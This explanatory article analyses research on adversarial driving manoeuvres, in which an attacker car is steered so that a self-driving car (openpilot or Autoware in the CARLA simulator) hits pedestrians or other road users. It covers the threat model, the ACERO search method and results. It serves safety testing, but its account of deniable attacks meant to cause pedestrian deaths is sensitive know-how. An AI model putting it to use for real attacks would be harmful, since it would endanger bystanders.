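# Manoeuvre attacks on self-driving cars that lead to pedestrian collisions

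## What is a manoeuvre attack on a self-driving car?

A manoeuvre attack is an attack on a self-driving car in which the attacker only drives another car. For example, a self-driving car (the victim car) approaches a marked crossing on a city street at an ordinary speed as a person steps off the kerb. Just ahead of it is the attacker car, which a person or program is driving so as to make the victim car fail. The attacker car slows, fills the view of the victim car's camera, and then pulls away. By the time the camera has a clear view of the pedestrian, the victim car can no longer stop in time. The attacker car has not touched the pedestrian or the victim car, and a witness might think it was just driven clumsily.

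*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest treatment of the idea. Their program, ACERO, uses a driving simulator to search for manoeuvres that make an automated car break a safety rule. It found 341 such breaches in 7,000 test cases, and in 29 of them the victim car hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

A manoeuvre attack involves an attacker car, a victim car, and a third party that the victim car may hit, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vehicle. The attacker uses only the steering, throttle and brakes of the attacker car, and does not break into the victim car's computer, jam its sensors or leave anything on the road. The attack causes harm only through the victim car's own driving decisions, so a victim car that drives well enough defeats it.

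Some of these manoeuvres differ from everyday bad driving only in intent. Song and colleagues point to a video in which a passing car, with no apparent malicious intent, led Tesla's Autopilot to steer off the road until the driver took over.

### How the victim car decides what to do

Driving software is usually a chain of modules, each feeding the next. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw readings. Perception turns these into a list of objects, such as cars and pedestrians. Tracking follows each object over time to estimate its speed and direction. Prediction forecasts where each object will go, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as the bridge between perception and planning. Planning picks the car's own path and speed. Control converts that plan into steering,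 throttle and brake commands.

An early mistake can pass through every module in this chain. If a van hides a pedestrian, perception lists no pedestrian, tracking has nothing to follow, prediction forecasts no crossing, and the planner keeps the car's speed. Every module after perception has worked correctly on the information it had. Not all errors spread this far, and the survey *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) maps the conditions under which sensor errors pass from module to module and reach the physical world. A manoeuvre attack aims to cause what engineers call a system-level failure, in which the whole car does something wrong, such as hitting a person, as opposed to one model inside it producing a wrong output.

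One of Song and colleagues' examples involves no pedestrian but shows how one car's manoeuvres can make another crash. The victim car follows the attacker car towards a bend. The attacker car brakes, blocking the view ahead, then speeds up and turns. The victim car carries straight on, over the pavement and into a concrete wall. The researchers argue that a human driver would have seen the bend earlier and remembered it.

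The victim car in that example ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The study's other program was Autoware 1.14.0, an open-source system for more fully automated driving. Autoware has changed a good deal since then. According to Autoware's *Architecture design*, version 2.0 adds AI planning alongside the older rule-based modules. The study's results therefore describe the versions tested at the time.

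### Who is supposed to be watching the road

Whether a human could still prevent the collision depends on the car's level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual scale, which sorts driving features into levels 0 to 5 by the roles of human and machine. Levels 2 to 4 are the relevant ones for manoeuvre attacks.

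At Level 2 the system handles both steering and speed, but a human driver must supervise it, watch for hazards and step in at once when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under set conditions, for instance in slow motorway traffic. The person in the seat need not supervise, but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system also works only under set conditions, but it needs no such rescuer: if something goes wrong, it brings the car to a safe state by itself, and anyone on board is a passenger. (Song and colleagues describe Level 3 as requiring a driver who is alert at all times, which is stricter than SAE's own wording.)

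Song and colleagues used openpilot to represent Level 2 and Autoware to represent Level 4. They treated responding to pedestrians as a task for Levels 3 and 4, so they tested it only on Autoware. At Level 4, nobody on board is responsible for noticing a pedestrian the software misses.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The scale excludes it because it acts only for a moment. ACERO's victim cars had no AEB because the simulators did not support it.

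### Why the research happens in a simulator

Nobody can ethically test a manoeuvre attack with a real person on the crossing. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) similarly built CARLA, the open-source simulator that ACERO uses, because some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. CARLA's server runs a simulated town with streets, weather, traffic and pedestrians. A client program sends steering, throttle and brake commands to the server and gets back sensor readings, which the driving software uses to decide on the next command.

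In this arrangement, called closed-loop simulation, what the driving software does changes what it senses next. When a recorded drive is replayed instead, the car follows its old path whatever the software decides. The two methods can give very different results. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied a different kind of attack, in which false data reach a car that shares its perception with others. It tested the attacks first on recorded drives and then in closed-loop runs in CARLA, where corrupting what the car perceived did not always change how it drove. An attack meant to cause needless braking did so on 9 of 12 clear roads, and one meant to suppress braking delayed it in 4 of 10 cases.

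Manoeuvre attacks need the closed loop even more, because the attacker also responds to the victim car. If the victim car brakes, the attacker's best next move changes. Song and colleagues chose CARLA over LGSVL, another popular simulator, because in LGSVL they had to set all of the attacker car's commands in advance when the victim car ran real driving software.

They used CARLA versions 0.9.1 and 0.9.11. CARLA's developers have since rebuilt its graphics on a newer engine (*CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, 2024), so a camera-based program tested today could receive rather different images.

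### Time to collision

The researchers also need a number for how close the victim car has come to hitting someone. Distance alone will not do, since ten metres is plenty at walking pace and very little at 50 km/h. The standard answer is time to collision (TTC), which Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, trace to work by Hayward in 1972. It is the time left before two road users meet if both carry on exactly as they are. For two road users on the same line,

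$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_c}$$

where *d* is the gap between them and *v<sub>c</sub>* is the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. If the gap is not shrinking, TTC is infinite. (Song and colleagues print the fraction with its sign the other way round for a car approaching from behind, but their definition in words is the usual one.)

Suppose a car travels at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, towards a person standing 30 metres ahead. The time to collision (TTC) is 3 seconds. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car covers 5 metres before braking and about 7 while braking, so it stops about 18 metres short of the person. Now suppose the car has the same speed and brakes, but another vehicle hides the person until the gap is 10 metres. TTC is only 1 second when the person comes into view. The car still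 needs about 12 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 20 km/h.

An early Swedish method for judging traffic conflicts at an urban junction counted a conflict as serious if the time to collision (TTC) was under 1.5 seconds when a road user began evasive action. Even among these serious conflicts, only about one in 100,000 ended in a crash, according to Davis and colleagues.

TTC assumes constant velocity, and *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that such measures may become unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react strategically. An attacker car does all of these on purpose. This matters less in the pedestrian cases, because there ACERO measures TTC between the victim car and the pedestrian, and the attacker car's swerving affects TTC only through its effect on the victim car. But a person waiting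 at the kerb can go from an infinite TTC to a very short one by taking a single step.

### What ACERO's attacker knows and wants

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, goals and limits. In Song and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows which driving software the victim car runs and can measure that car's speed and relative position with the attacker car's own cameras and LiDAR. The attacker searches for a harmful manoeuvre beforehand in a simulator, because trial and error on a real road would be unsafe and impractical. An automated attacker car can then carry out the manoeuvre, or a human driver can roughly imitate it.

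The attacker wants the victim car to collide with someone or something else, while keeping the attacker car undamaged and within certain traffic rules. The attacker car must obey signals and signs, including speed limits, and drive in the correct lane. Song and colleagues chose these rules because they apply across countries and states and because breaking them is a major cause of real accidents. The simulator implements the two conditions as seven constraints, which also rule out extreme braking or throttle and require a safe distance from nearby vehicles.

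The researchers call an attack within these limits "low liability". I̶t̶

 is a generous name. The list has no rule against careless or dangerous driving, which many countries punish even when the driver kept to the speed limit and the lane. Someone who plans for another car to run a person down has also planned a serious crime, however tidy the driving. What the constraints give the attacker is deniability.

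They also make the search harder, and Song and colleagues say that dropping some of them could uncover more attacks. Other assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker is assumed to know the victim car's software, which is easy if the software is open-source but much harder if a company keeps it secret. The researchers also placed a pedestrian in the simulated scene, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for one to come along.

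### Three things that look similar

Song and colleagues exclude ramming the victim car because the attacker would lose both safety and deniability. Ramming would also reveal little about the driving software, since even a perfect driver cannot always avoid a deliberate collision. A search program with no constraints would soon settle on ramming, because it is the obvious way to cause a crash.

In other research, the pedestrian is the adversary. Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023), in *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, trained a simulated pedestrian by trial and error, rewarding it for colliding with a car as hard as possible. It learned to head straight for the car in the last moments. This can expose weaknesses in a braking system, but it involves only the car and the pedestrian, whereas in a manoeuvre attack the pedestrian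 is a bystander.

Manoeuvre attacks most closely resemble ordinary safety tests with difficult traffic, and ACERO itself can serve as such a test. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, also steer a simulated car into conflict with the car under test. They want to find collisions that are the tested system's fault, so they count a collision against it only if a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Their main driver model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions they generated in city traffic. ACERO instead checks whether the attacker car stayed unharmed and within the listed rules. It does not run a model of a careful driver through the same scene, so a breach in its results does not by itself prove that a careful human would have done better.

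Tests of this kind can also make the attacker's role unclear. *KG-ASG* (2026) notes that existing methods often fail to separate the vehicle responsible for a conflict from vehicles that only block or apply pressure. In a manoeuvre attack, one of these other vehicles may be the attacker.

### Patch attacks

A patch attack places a computed image in a scene to make a vision model misinterpret the scene. For example, *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, 2026) put such patches on simulated pedestrians in CARLA and tested whether the patches could make an automated car stop.

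## How does a program search for a harmful manoeuvre?

ACERO finds harmful manoeuvres by trial and error in the CARLA simulator. It tries several brief driving commands for the attacker car, measures how close each brings the victim car to breaking a safety rule, keeps the command that brings it closest, and continues from there.

Engineers call the general approach falsification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes it as a search for counterexamples. An engineer writes a rule that a system should obey, and a program looks for inputs that make the system break that rule. In the paper's main example, the inputs are the throttle and brake of the car under test, whereas in ACERO they are the controls of the attacker car.

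For each run, a template file sets the road, the weather and the other traffic. The program then picks the attacker car from 27 models of saloon, SUV and truck, and randomly sets the starting positions and speeds of the attacker and victim cars. To test how the victim car responds to pedestrians, Song and colleagues placed people on the pavement or on a marked crossing at a junction.

### The rules the victim car has to keep

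Song and colleagues call each safety rule a mission. Two of the researchers took 2.5 hours to derive seven missions from guidance by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency.

| Mission | What the victim car must do | What the formula checks | Software tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| StayLane | Stay in its lane | Distance to the lane's edge | openpilot |
| FollowCar | Follow the car ahead safely | TTC with the car ahead | openpilot |
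| DriveAllowed | Keep out of restricted areas, such as pavements | Distance to the area | Autoware |
| ReactSO | Respond to static obstacles in the road | TTC with the obstacle | Autoware |
| ReactLC | Respond to vehicles that change lane or cut in | TTC with that vehicle | Autoware |
| ReactEV | Respond to oncoming vehicles that encroach on its path | TTC with that vehicle | Autoware |
| ReactMO | Respond to cyclists, pedestrians, animals and other moving objects | TTC with each of them | Autoware |

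The last four missions match, almost word for word, entries in a list of driving skills from the research group California PATH. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) reproduces the list. NHTSA distributed that report with a disclaimer that the opinions in it are not necessarily the agency's. The missions are therefore a reasonable account of what a competent automated car should do, but they are not legal duties. The PATH list also includes skills for which ACERO has no mission, such as detecting emergency vehicles and roadworks.

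Song and colleagues wrote the missions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The formula for staying in lane is

$$\Box\,\big(\mathrm{Dist}(vv,\ \text{current-lane}) > 0\big)$$

The box □ means "always", and *vv* stands for the victim vehicle. Dist is the shortest straight-line distance, in metres, from the victim car to a place where it must not go. The label "current-lane" is slightly misleading, because the car is already in the lane and the distance is measured to the markings at the lane's edge. The formula requires that there always be some distance between the victim car and the edge of its lane. The calculation uses a single pair of coordinates for the car, which, taken literally, would allow two wheels over the line before the distance reaches zero.

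The formula for pedestrians and cyclists is longer:

$$\Box\,\big(\mathrm{TTC}(vv, bic) > \tau \;\wedge\; \mathrm{TTC}(vv, ped) > \tau \;\wedge\; \mathrm{TTC}(vv, ani) > \tau\big)$$

TTC is the time to collision between the victim car and a bicycle (*bic*), a pedestrian (*ped*) or an animal (*ani*). The symbol ∧ means "and", and τ is a threshold in seconds. The victim car must always be more than τ seconds away from hitting any of the three.

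For this mission, τ is the time the victim car needs to stop under full braking. For the car-following mission, Song and colleagues add a human reaction time, presumably because openpilot relies on a human supervisor. They based the braking time on the manufacturer's documentation and the reaction time on earlier research, but give no figure for either.

### The robustness score

A formula like this is either true or false, which gives the search little guidance. Nearly every command leaves the rule unbroken, so the program could not tell a command that almost caused a crash from one that had no effect.

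ACERO therefore calculates a robustness score, which is positive if the victim car keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score is the margin by which the car kept or broke the rule. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A car that peaks at 119.6 scores about +0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 scores about −0.2.

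*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives a compact set of rules for calculating a longer formula's score from the scores of simpler ones. If a requirement is that a value be at least a certain threshold, its score is the value minus the threshold. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, since the weaker one decides whether the whole statement holds. For the same reason, "always" takes the lowest score over the period.

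In ACERO, the missions about collisions have the score

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{TTC} - \tau$$

and the missions about position simply use the distance to the forbidden area. Song and colleagues do not spell out how they combine the three parts of the pedestrian formula. Under the standard rule, the score would come from whichever pedestrian, cyclist or animal the victim car is due to hit soonest.

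The program recalculates the score after each command and stops at the first breach. The published pseudocode continues as long as the score is zero or more, but the lane-keeping score is a distance, which can't be negative, so a lane-keeping run would never register a breach. Song and colleagues' conference slides instead count a score of zero as a broken mission, which is the sensible reading.

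ACERO pursues only one mission per run, because a search that followed two at once could easily achieve neither. For example, one mission might reward the attacker car for making the victim car hit another vehicle, while another might reward it for driving the victim car off the road. The scores would also be awkward to combine, as some are in seconds and others in metres.

### A worked example of the score

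The numbers in this example are invented. A victim car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a person standing in its path. Full braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 seconds to stop, and this stopping time is the threshold τ.

| Distance to the person | Time to collision (TTC) | Score (TTC − 1.67 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 2.50 s | +0.83 s |
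| 20 m | 2.00 s | +0.33 s |
| 16 m | 1.60 s | −0.07 s |

The mission is broken when the car is 16 metres from the person. But if the car brakes fully at once, it stops within 8.3 metres, more than 7 metres short of the person.

The algebra shows where the gap comes from. With speed *v*, full braking *a* and distance *d*, the score is

$$\frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{a}$$

which reaches zero when *d* = *v*²/*a*. The bare braking distance, with no allowance for reaction time, is *v*²/2*a*, exactly half as much. In the example, the score reaches zero at 16.7 metres and the braking distance is 8.3 metres. The factor of two arises because time to collision assumes that the car keeps its speed. A car that brakes steadily to a halt averages only half its starting speed, so in the same time it travels half as far.

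So for a stationary pedestrian, the threshold includes a safety margin. After the mission breaks, the example car has 0.83 seconds to start full braking and still avoid hitting the person. Some margin is reasonable because software and brakes take time to respond, but it also means that a broken mission does not necessarily lead to a collision.

A car can break this mission while driving quite well. Suppose the same car starts braking firmly 13 metres from the person, slowing by 4 metres per second every second. It stops half a metre short, but its score when it started braking was −0.37. If a person instead steps out 12 metres ahead, the score is negative before the software can react. The mission's description requires the car to respond to pedestrians, but the formula only measures how close the car is to hitting one, so it does not distinguish a slow response from a late warning.

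For these reasons, a count of broken missions means little without a count of collisions. Song and colleagues recorded both, and the two differ a lot for some missions. In one set of tests, openpilot left its lane 63 times but hit something in 6 of those cases.

### What the attacker car may not do

ACERO enforces some of the seven constraints on the attacker car by limiting which commands it can generate, and others by trying a command and checking what happens.

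| Constraint | What it requires of the attacker car | How ACERO enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey_Signals | Obey traffic signals and signs, including speed limits | Monitors speed and position; above the speed limit, it does not increase the throttle |
| NoWrong_Way | Stay on the correct side of the road | Monitors position and lane |
| NoTwo_Feet | Never press throttle and brake together | Uses one number for both pedals: positive for throttle, negative for brake |
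| NoExceeding_Operations | Avoid extreme commands | Samples pedal and steering values only between −0.6 and 0.6, where 1 is the maximum |
| NoCrash_Traffic | Hit no other road user | Simulates the command and rejects it if there is a crash |
| SafeDist_FollowVehicle | Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Simulates the command and rejects it if TTC is too short |
| SafeDist_LaneChange | Keep a safe distance when changing lane | Simulates the command and rejects it if TTC is too short |

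The program uses the simulator to check whether a command is safe for the attacker car. If the command leads to a crash, the program restores the scene and tries a different one. In principle, it could instead work out the safe positions beforehand and steer only towards those, but that would take a detailed physical model of the attacker car and everyone else in the scene. Song and colleagues considered this too difficult and relied on the simulator, which already contains such a model.

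Some of the constraints are looser than their names suggest. Song and colleagues' example of the speed-limit constraint, adding no throttle once the car is over the limit, takes effect only after the car is speeding. The braking limit of 0.6 is meant to prevent brake-checking, where a driver slams on the brakes to intimidate the car behind, but it still allows firm braking. The rule on following distance covers only the gap between the attacker car and the vehicle ahead, so the attacker car can still slow down in front of the victim car, as it does in the researchers' example of the crash at the bend.

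Users can add local traffic laws to the list, and a stricter list would show how many of the published manoeuvres depend on gaps in the current one.

### How the search chooses a command

A command consists of a pedal value and a steering value. Even with the limits above, the combinations are endless, so ACERO first reduces them to a manageable set. It divides the area of road that the attacker car could physically reach with its next command into a grid of *n* by *n* cells. Hard left and hard right steering set the sides of this area, full throttle sets the far end, and full braking sets the near end. The user chooses *n*, and a larger value makes the search finer but slower.

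The program then goes through the following steps:

1. Pick a random point in each cell and work out a command that steers the attacker car towards it.
2. Run one of these commands in the simulator. If the attacker car breaks a constraint, discard the command.
3. Otherwise, note the victim car's score and the distance between the two cars.
4. Restore the scene and test the next command, until none are left.
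5. Choose the command with the lowest score. If several tie, choose the one that leaves the attacker car closest to the victim car.
6. Run the chosen command for good and start again from the new situation.

The run ends when the victim car breaks its mission. If the program reaches a maximum number of commands first, it starts over with different positions and speeds.

This is a form of hill climbing, in which the program takes whichever single step helps most at each point. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explain why people often use such simple methods for falsification. The score comes from a complicated simulation and from repeatedly taking the lowest or highest of several values, so it changes in jumps and kinks, and methods that rely on smooth slopes do not work well. But some manoeuvres might need the attacker car to drop back first and cause the collision several seconds later. ACERO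 would find one of these only by luck, because the first step would make the score worse. The published manoeuvres are the ones that this kind of search can reach, and there may well be others.

In the pedestrian mission, the score falls whatever the attacker car does while the victim car drives at constant speed towards a stationary person, because the time to collision drops by one second every second. A command to the attacker car is useful if it stops the victim car from braking when it otherwise would. Until that moment, many commands probably give almost the same score, so the choice depends on the tie-break, which draws the attacker car towards the victim car. Song and colleagues included the tie-break to put the attacker car in a better position for later steps. Because the score can fall without the attacker car, a falling score is weak evidence that the attacker car has achieved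 anything, and checking this requires running the same scene without it.

### The guidance vector

Testing every cell at every step would take a long time, so after the first command ACERO narrows the choice using a record of how the two cars have just moved relative to each other. Song and colleagues call this record the attack guidance vector.

The relative position of the cars at time *t* is the attacker car's position minus the victim car's position:

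$$RP(t) = pos_{attacker}(t) - pos_{victim}(t)$$

The guidance vector is the change in this since the previous step:

$$AGV(t) = RP(t) - RP(t-1)$$

For example, suppose the attacker car was 3 metres to the right of the victim car and 5 metres ahead, and is now 2 metres to the right and 6 metres ahead (these numbers are also invented). Its relative position has changed from (3, 5) to (2, 6), so the guidance vector is (−1, 1), which means it has moved left and forwards relative to the victim car. For the next command, the program samples only cells that involve steering left and pressing the throttle.

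The assumption is that a change which has just brought the victim car closer to failure is worth continuing. This is plausible over a second or so of driving, and it saves a lot of work. But it is approximate, because the vector combines the movements of both cars. If the victim car brakes, the attacker car moves forwards relative to it even if its throttle hasn't changed, and the program will still sample commands with more throttle.

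### Why the program replays the whole run

The program must be able to return to the same situation to test several commands from it. The obvious method is to rewind by one step, putting both cars back where they were at their earlier speeds, and continue from there.

Rewinding the simulation is complicated by the driving software's memory. According to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), openpilot's lane-detection model receives the current camera image together with 512 numbers that summarise what it extracted from the previous frame. This normally helps, because lane lines hardly change from one frame to the next. But if the simulator moves the cars back and leaves the software running, those numbers still describe the situation that the program has just undone. The victim car would then react to a mixture of two histories, and a failure might come from the rewinding rather than from the attacker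 car.

ACERO avoids this by resetting the scene to the start, clearing the old images from the software's memory, and repeating all the earlier commands up to the point where it will try something new. Song and colleagues call this reset-rewinding.

The search is slow because the program must repeat all the earlier commands before testing a candidate for the next one, so tests get longer as the sequence grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid has 16 cells and a run needs 10 commands. If the program tried all 16 cells at every step, it would execute about 880 commands in total. If the guidance vector cut the choice to 4 cells after the first step, the total would fall to about 230.

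An attack on openpilot took 251 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent generating the manoeuvre. An attack on Autoware took 542 seconds, including 326 to set up the scene, because Autoware has many more modules to start. If all 7,000 test cases took these average times, the study would have needed about 37 days of computing, or 12 days on the researchers' three desktop computers, which a small team could manage. Adapting ACERO from openpilot to Autoware took two of the researchers about 20 hours. They could not adapt it to Apollo, another open-source driving system, because the unofficial link between Apollo and CARLA moves the car by teleporting it from point to point, which makes its braking and steering meaningless.

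Replaying a run only works if the same commands produce the same result each time, and CARLA does not guarantee that. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeatedly ran identical scenes with cars and pedestrians. Under some conditions, positions strayed from their average by up to 59 centimetres. The researchers considered 1 centimetre acceptable for testing in towns, and CARLA achieved this only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the simulation stopped at the first collision. One cause of the variation is that game engines share tasks between processor cores in an order that can change from run to run.

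More recently, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin examined CARLA and a second simulator, MetaDrive, and found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky, meaning that the same test could give different results on different runs.

At 10 metres per second, a difference of 59 centimetres changes the time to collision by about 0.06 seconds. That is small compared with a threshold of 1.67 seconds, but it may be larger than the difference between two candidate commands. If so, simulator noise could determine which command ACERO chooses. Song and colleagues do not report how closely their replays matched the original runs.

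This affects how efficient the search is and whether the same manoeuvre would succeed a second time. The breaches they found are still real, because in each case the victim car broke its mission in a complete simulated run.

### Grouping the successful manoeuvres

Repeated searches tend to find slightly different versions of the same manoeuvre, so ACERO groups the successful paths to let developers look for a common cause.

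The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The length of a movement makes no difference, so a short swerve to the left resembles a long one.

To decide whether two paths belong in the same group, the program calculates the cosine of the angle between the attacker car's trajectory and the line from the victim car's starting position to the attacker car at each step of both paths. It subtracts one path's cosine from the other's at each step and adds up the differences. If one path is longer, the program slides the shorter one along it and keeps the lowest total. It groups the two paths together if this total is below a threshold.

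The published version of this calculation adds the differences with their plus and minus signs, so a large difference early in the manoeuvre can cancel out an opposite one later, and two rather different paths can have a low total. Adding the sizes of the differences would avoid this.

The thresholds also differ from mission to mission, because a path on a fast highway covers much more ground than one in a city street. Song and colleagues do not give the values they used. They sorted the 341 breaches into 28 groups, 13 for openpilot and 15 for Autoware, and describe these as 28 unique attacks. That number depends partly on the thresholds, since stricter ones would have split the same breaches into more groups.

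## How often did the manoeuvres lead to a pedestrian being hit?

In Song and colleagues' 7,000 test cases, the victim car hit a pedestrian or cyclist 29 times, always with Autoware driving. Of these collisions, 28 happened in the 1,000 test cases where ACERO was used to try to make the car fail to respond to people and other moving objects. The researchers count pedestrians and cyclists together, so the number of pedestrians hit could be anything up to 29. Autoware might also have hit some of these people without the attack, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the attacker car caused.

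### How the researchers ran the tests

Song and colleagues tested each of the seven missions 500 times in a simple setting and 500 times in a busier one. The simple setting had CARLA's default weather and only the road users the mission needed. The busier setting added a road sign, a pedestrian, a vehicle and a cyclist, and the program drew the weather from distributions based on real data.

Openpilot 0.8.6 drove a simulated Tesla Model 3 in 2,000 test cases across the two missions for driver-assistance software. Autoware 1.14.0 drove a simulated Toyota Prius in 5,000 cases across the other five missions. The pedestrian mission was at a T-junction, and the missions for following a car and responding to a cut-in were on a highway.

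Each test case is a whole search, so a success rate of 3% means 3% of searches found a harmful manoeuvre. The rate does not measure the chance that a hostile driver would hurt someone on a single attempt, or the risk on an ordinary journey.

### What they found

| Mission | Software | Breaches, simple setting | Breaches, busier setting | Pedestrians or cyclists hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StayLane | openpilot | 63 | 38 | 0 |
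| FollowCar | openpilot | 40 | 78 | 0 |
| DriveAllowed | Autoware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReactSO (static obstacles) | Autoware | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| ReactLC (cut-ins) | Autoware | 42 | 15 | 0 |
| ReactEV (oncoming vehicles) | Autoware | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| ReactMO (pedestrians, cyclists, animals) | Autoware | 17 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | | 179 | 162 | 29 |

Openpilot accounted for 219 of the 341 breaches (11% of its test cases) and Autoware for 122 (2.4%). The two programs had different missions, so these rates do not show that Autoware is safer. ACERO never got Autoware to enter a restricted area because, as Song and colleagues explain, this version plans its route before setting off and keeps to it unless someone gives it a new destination.

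Three of the 28 groups of similar manoeuvres belong to the pedestrian mission. All 17 breaches in the simple setting fell into one group, and the 12 in the busier setting fell into two.

The busier setting produced about 9% fewer breaches overall. Song and colleagues attribute this to the extra traffic leaving the attacker car less room to manoeuvre within its constraints. That cannot fully explain the results, because breaches of the car-following mission almost doubled. The weather changed along with the traffic, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the pedestrian mission, the number of pedestrians and cyclists hit fell from 17 to 11, but with 500 cases in each setting, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

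All 240 breaches of the five missions that use time to collision (TTC) ended in a crash, compared with only 10 of the 101 lane-keeping breaches. The TTC result is odd because the threshold leaves the car some room to stop for a stationary pedestrian, so one would expect some near misses. Either the victim car never recovered, or the researchers counted these missions as broken only when there was a collision. The second explanation seems more likely, and if it is right, the results leave out every case in which a pedestrian narrowly escaped.

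*Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025), from a later project led by one of the ACERO researchers, gives an example of a pedestrian safety property that does not depend on how close the car comes to a collision. The property requires the car to eventually stop before a crosswalk whenever a pedestrian is crossing there. With a time limit in place of "eventually", a rule like this could record a failure to give way even when nobody was hit.

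### Which percentage to use

Song and colleagues report that 29 of the 341 breaches (8.5%) caused the victim car to hit a pedestrian or cyclist. That percentage covers only cases in which the search had succeeded. Across all 7,000 test cases, the rate was 0.41%.

But 0.41% understates how well ACERO does when it targets pedestrians. In the simple setting, pedestrians and cyclists appeared only in the pedestrian mission, so none could have been hit in 3,000 of the 7,000 cases. The most useful figure comes from the pedestrian mission itself, where 28 of 1,000 searches (2.8%) led to a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

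The remaining hit happened during the mission about oncoming vehicles. In the busier setting, the six non-pedestrian missions made up 3,000 test cases, all with a pedestrian and a cyclist in the scene, and this was the only time the victim car hit either of them. Bystanders may have been hit so rarely because ACERO was not targeting them, or because they were seldom in the victim car's way. The researchers do not report how often a pedestrian was in the car's path, which would show which explanation is right.

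The study's headline figure is much larger. Song and colleagues state in their abstract that 73.3% of the attacks made the victim car collide with another vehicle, a pedestrian or a static object. That is 250 of the 341 breaches, or 3.6% of all test cases. According to their results table, the victim car hit another vehicle in 203 of these collisions, a pedestrian or cyclist in 29 and a static object in 18. (Their text gives slightly different shares for vehicles and static objects. It seems to count six collisions from the static-obstacle mission as hits on objects, while the table lists them as hits on vehicles. The total is the same either way.)

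The car-following and cut-in missions, both on a highway, account for 175 of the 250 collisions. The 73.3% figure therefore mainly reflects cars hitting other cars in fast traffic and gives very little information about how often pedestrians were hit. It also depends on how many tests the researchers ran of each mission.

### Trucks and saloons

In the simple setting, the attacking vehicle was a truck in all 17 breaches of the pedestrian mission. No other mission's breaches depended so heavily on one type of vehicle.

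This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. ACERO picked each attacker car at random from 27 models. Song and colleagues do not say how many of those models were trucks, but even if half were, the chance of getting 17 trucks out of 17 would be one in 131,072. The real share was probably much smaller. CARLA's *Vehicle catalogue*, which describes a later version than the ones in the study, lists 34 vehicles with four or more wheels. Only four of them are trucks, or nine if the vans and the bus are included.

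The 3.4% success rate in the simple setting combines a rate of zero for saloons and SUVs with a much higher rate for trucks. If a third of the vehicle models were trucks, about 167 of the 500 searches used one, and about 10% of those succeeded. If trucks were as rare as they are in CARLA's current catalogue, their success rate was closer to 30%.

The pattern disappeared in the busier setting, where the attacker car was a saloon in eight of the 12 breaches, a truck in four and an SUV in none. (In one of the 12, the victim car hit another vehicle instead of a pedestrian or cyclist.) If the attacker car's size explained these breaches too, SUVs should have done at least as well as saloons, although there may have been few of them to choose from. Perhaps another vehicle hid the person, or the weather made the person harder to detect. Autoware might also have missed the person even on an empty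 road.

### Did the attacker car cause these collisions?

Song and colleagues also ran ACERO without its guidance. The attacker car still had to obey the seven constraints, but the program no longer used the victim car's score to choose the next command. They ran 100 unguided cases for each mission, all in the simple setting.

Guidance helped overall, but it is hard to say by how much, because the researchers' figures for the unguided search do not agree. They report that it succeeded in 1.4% of cases and also that it succeeded in 16 out of 700, which is 2.3%. The guided search succeeded in 5.1% of cases in the same setting, so it was either 3.7 or 2.2 times as successful. (Song and colleagues' own figure of 3.5 comes from the 1.4% and the guided success rate across both settings.)

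An effect of about this size is plausible. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes another program that searches for failures in CARLA by changing the traffic, weather and road surface. The program found an average of 19 misbehaviours by Autoware in six hours when it used feedback on how badly the car was driving, and 10 when it did not.

In the pedestrian mission, unlike in the others, the unguided search succeeded about as often as the guided one. Song and colleagues concluded from the driving logs that Autoware's object tracking was failing to detect small moving objects such as bicycles and pedestrians. They write that the attacker car's movements therefore did not affect how Autoware behaved towards these objects.

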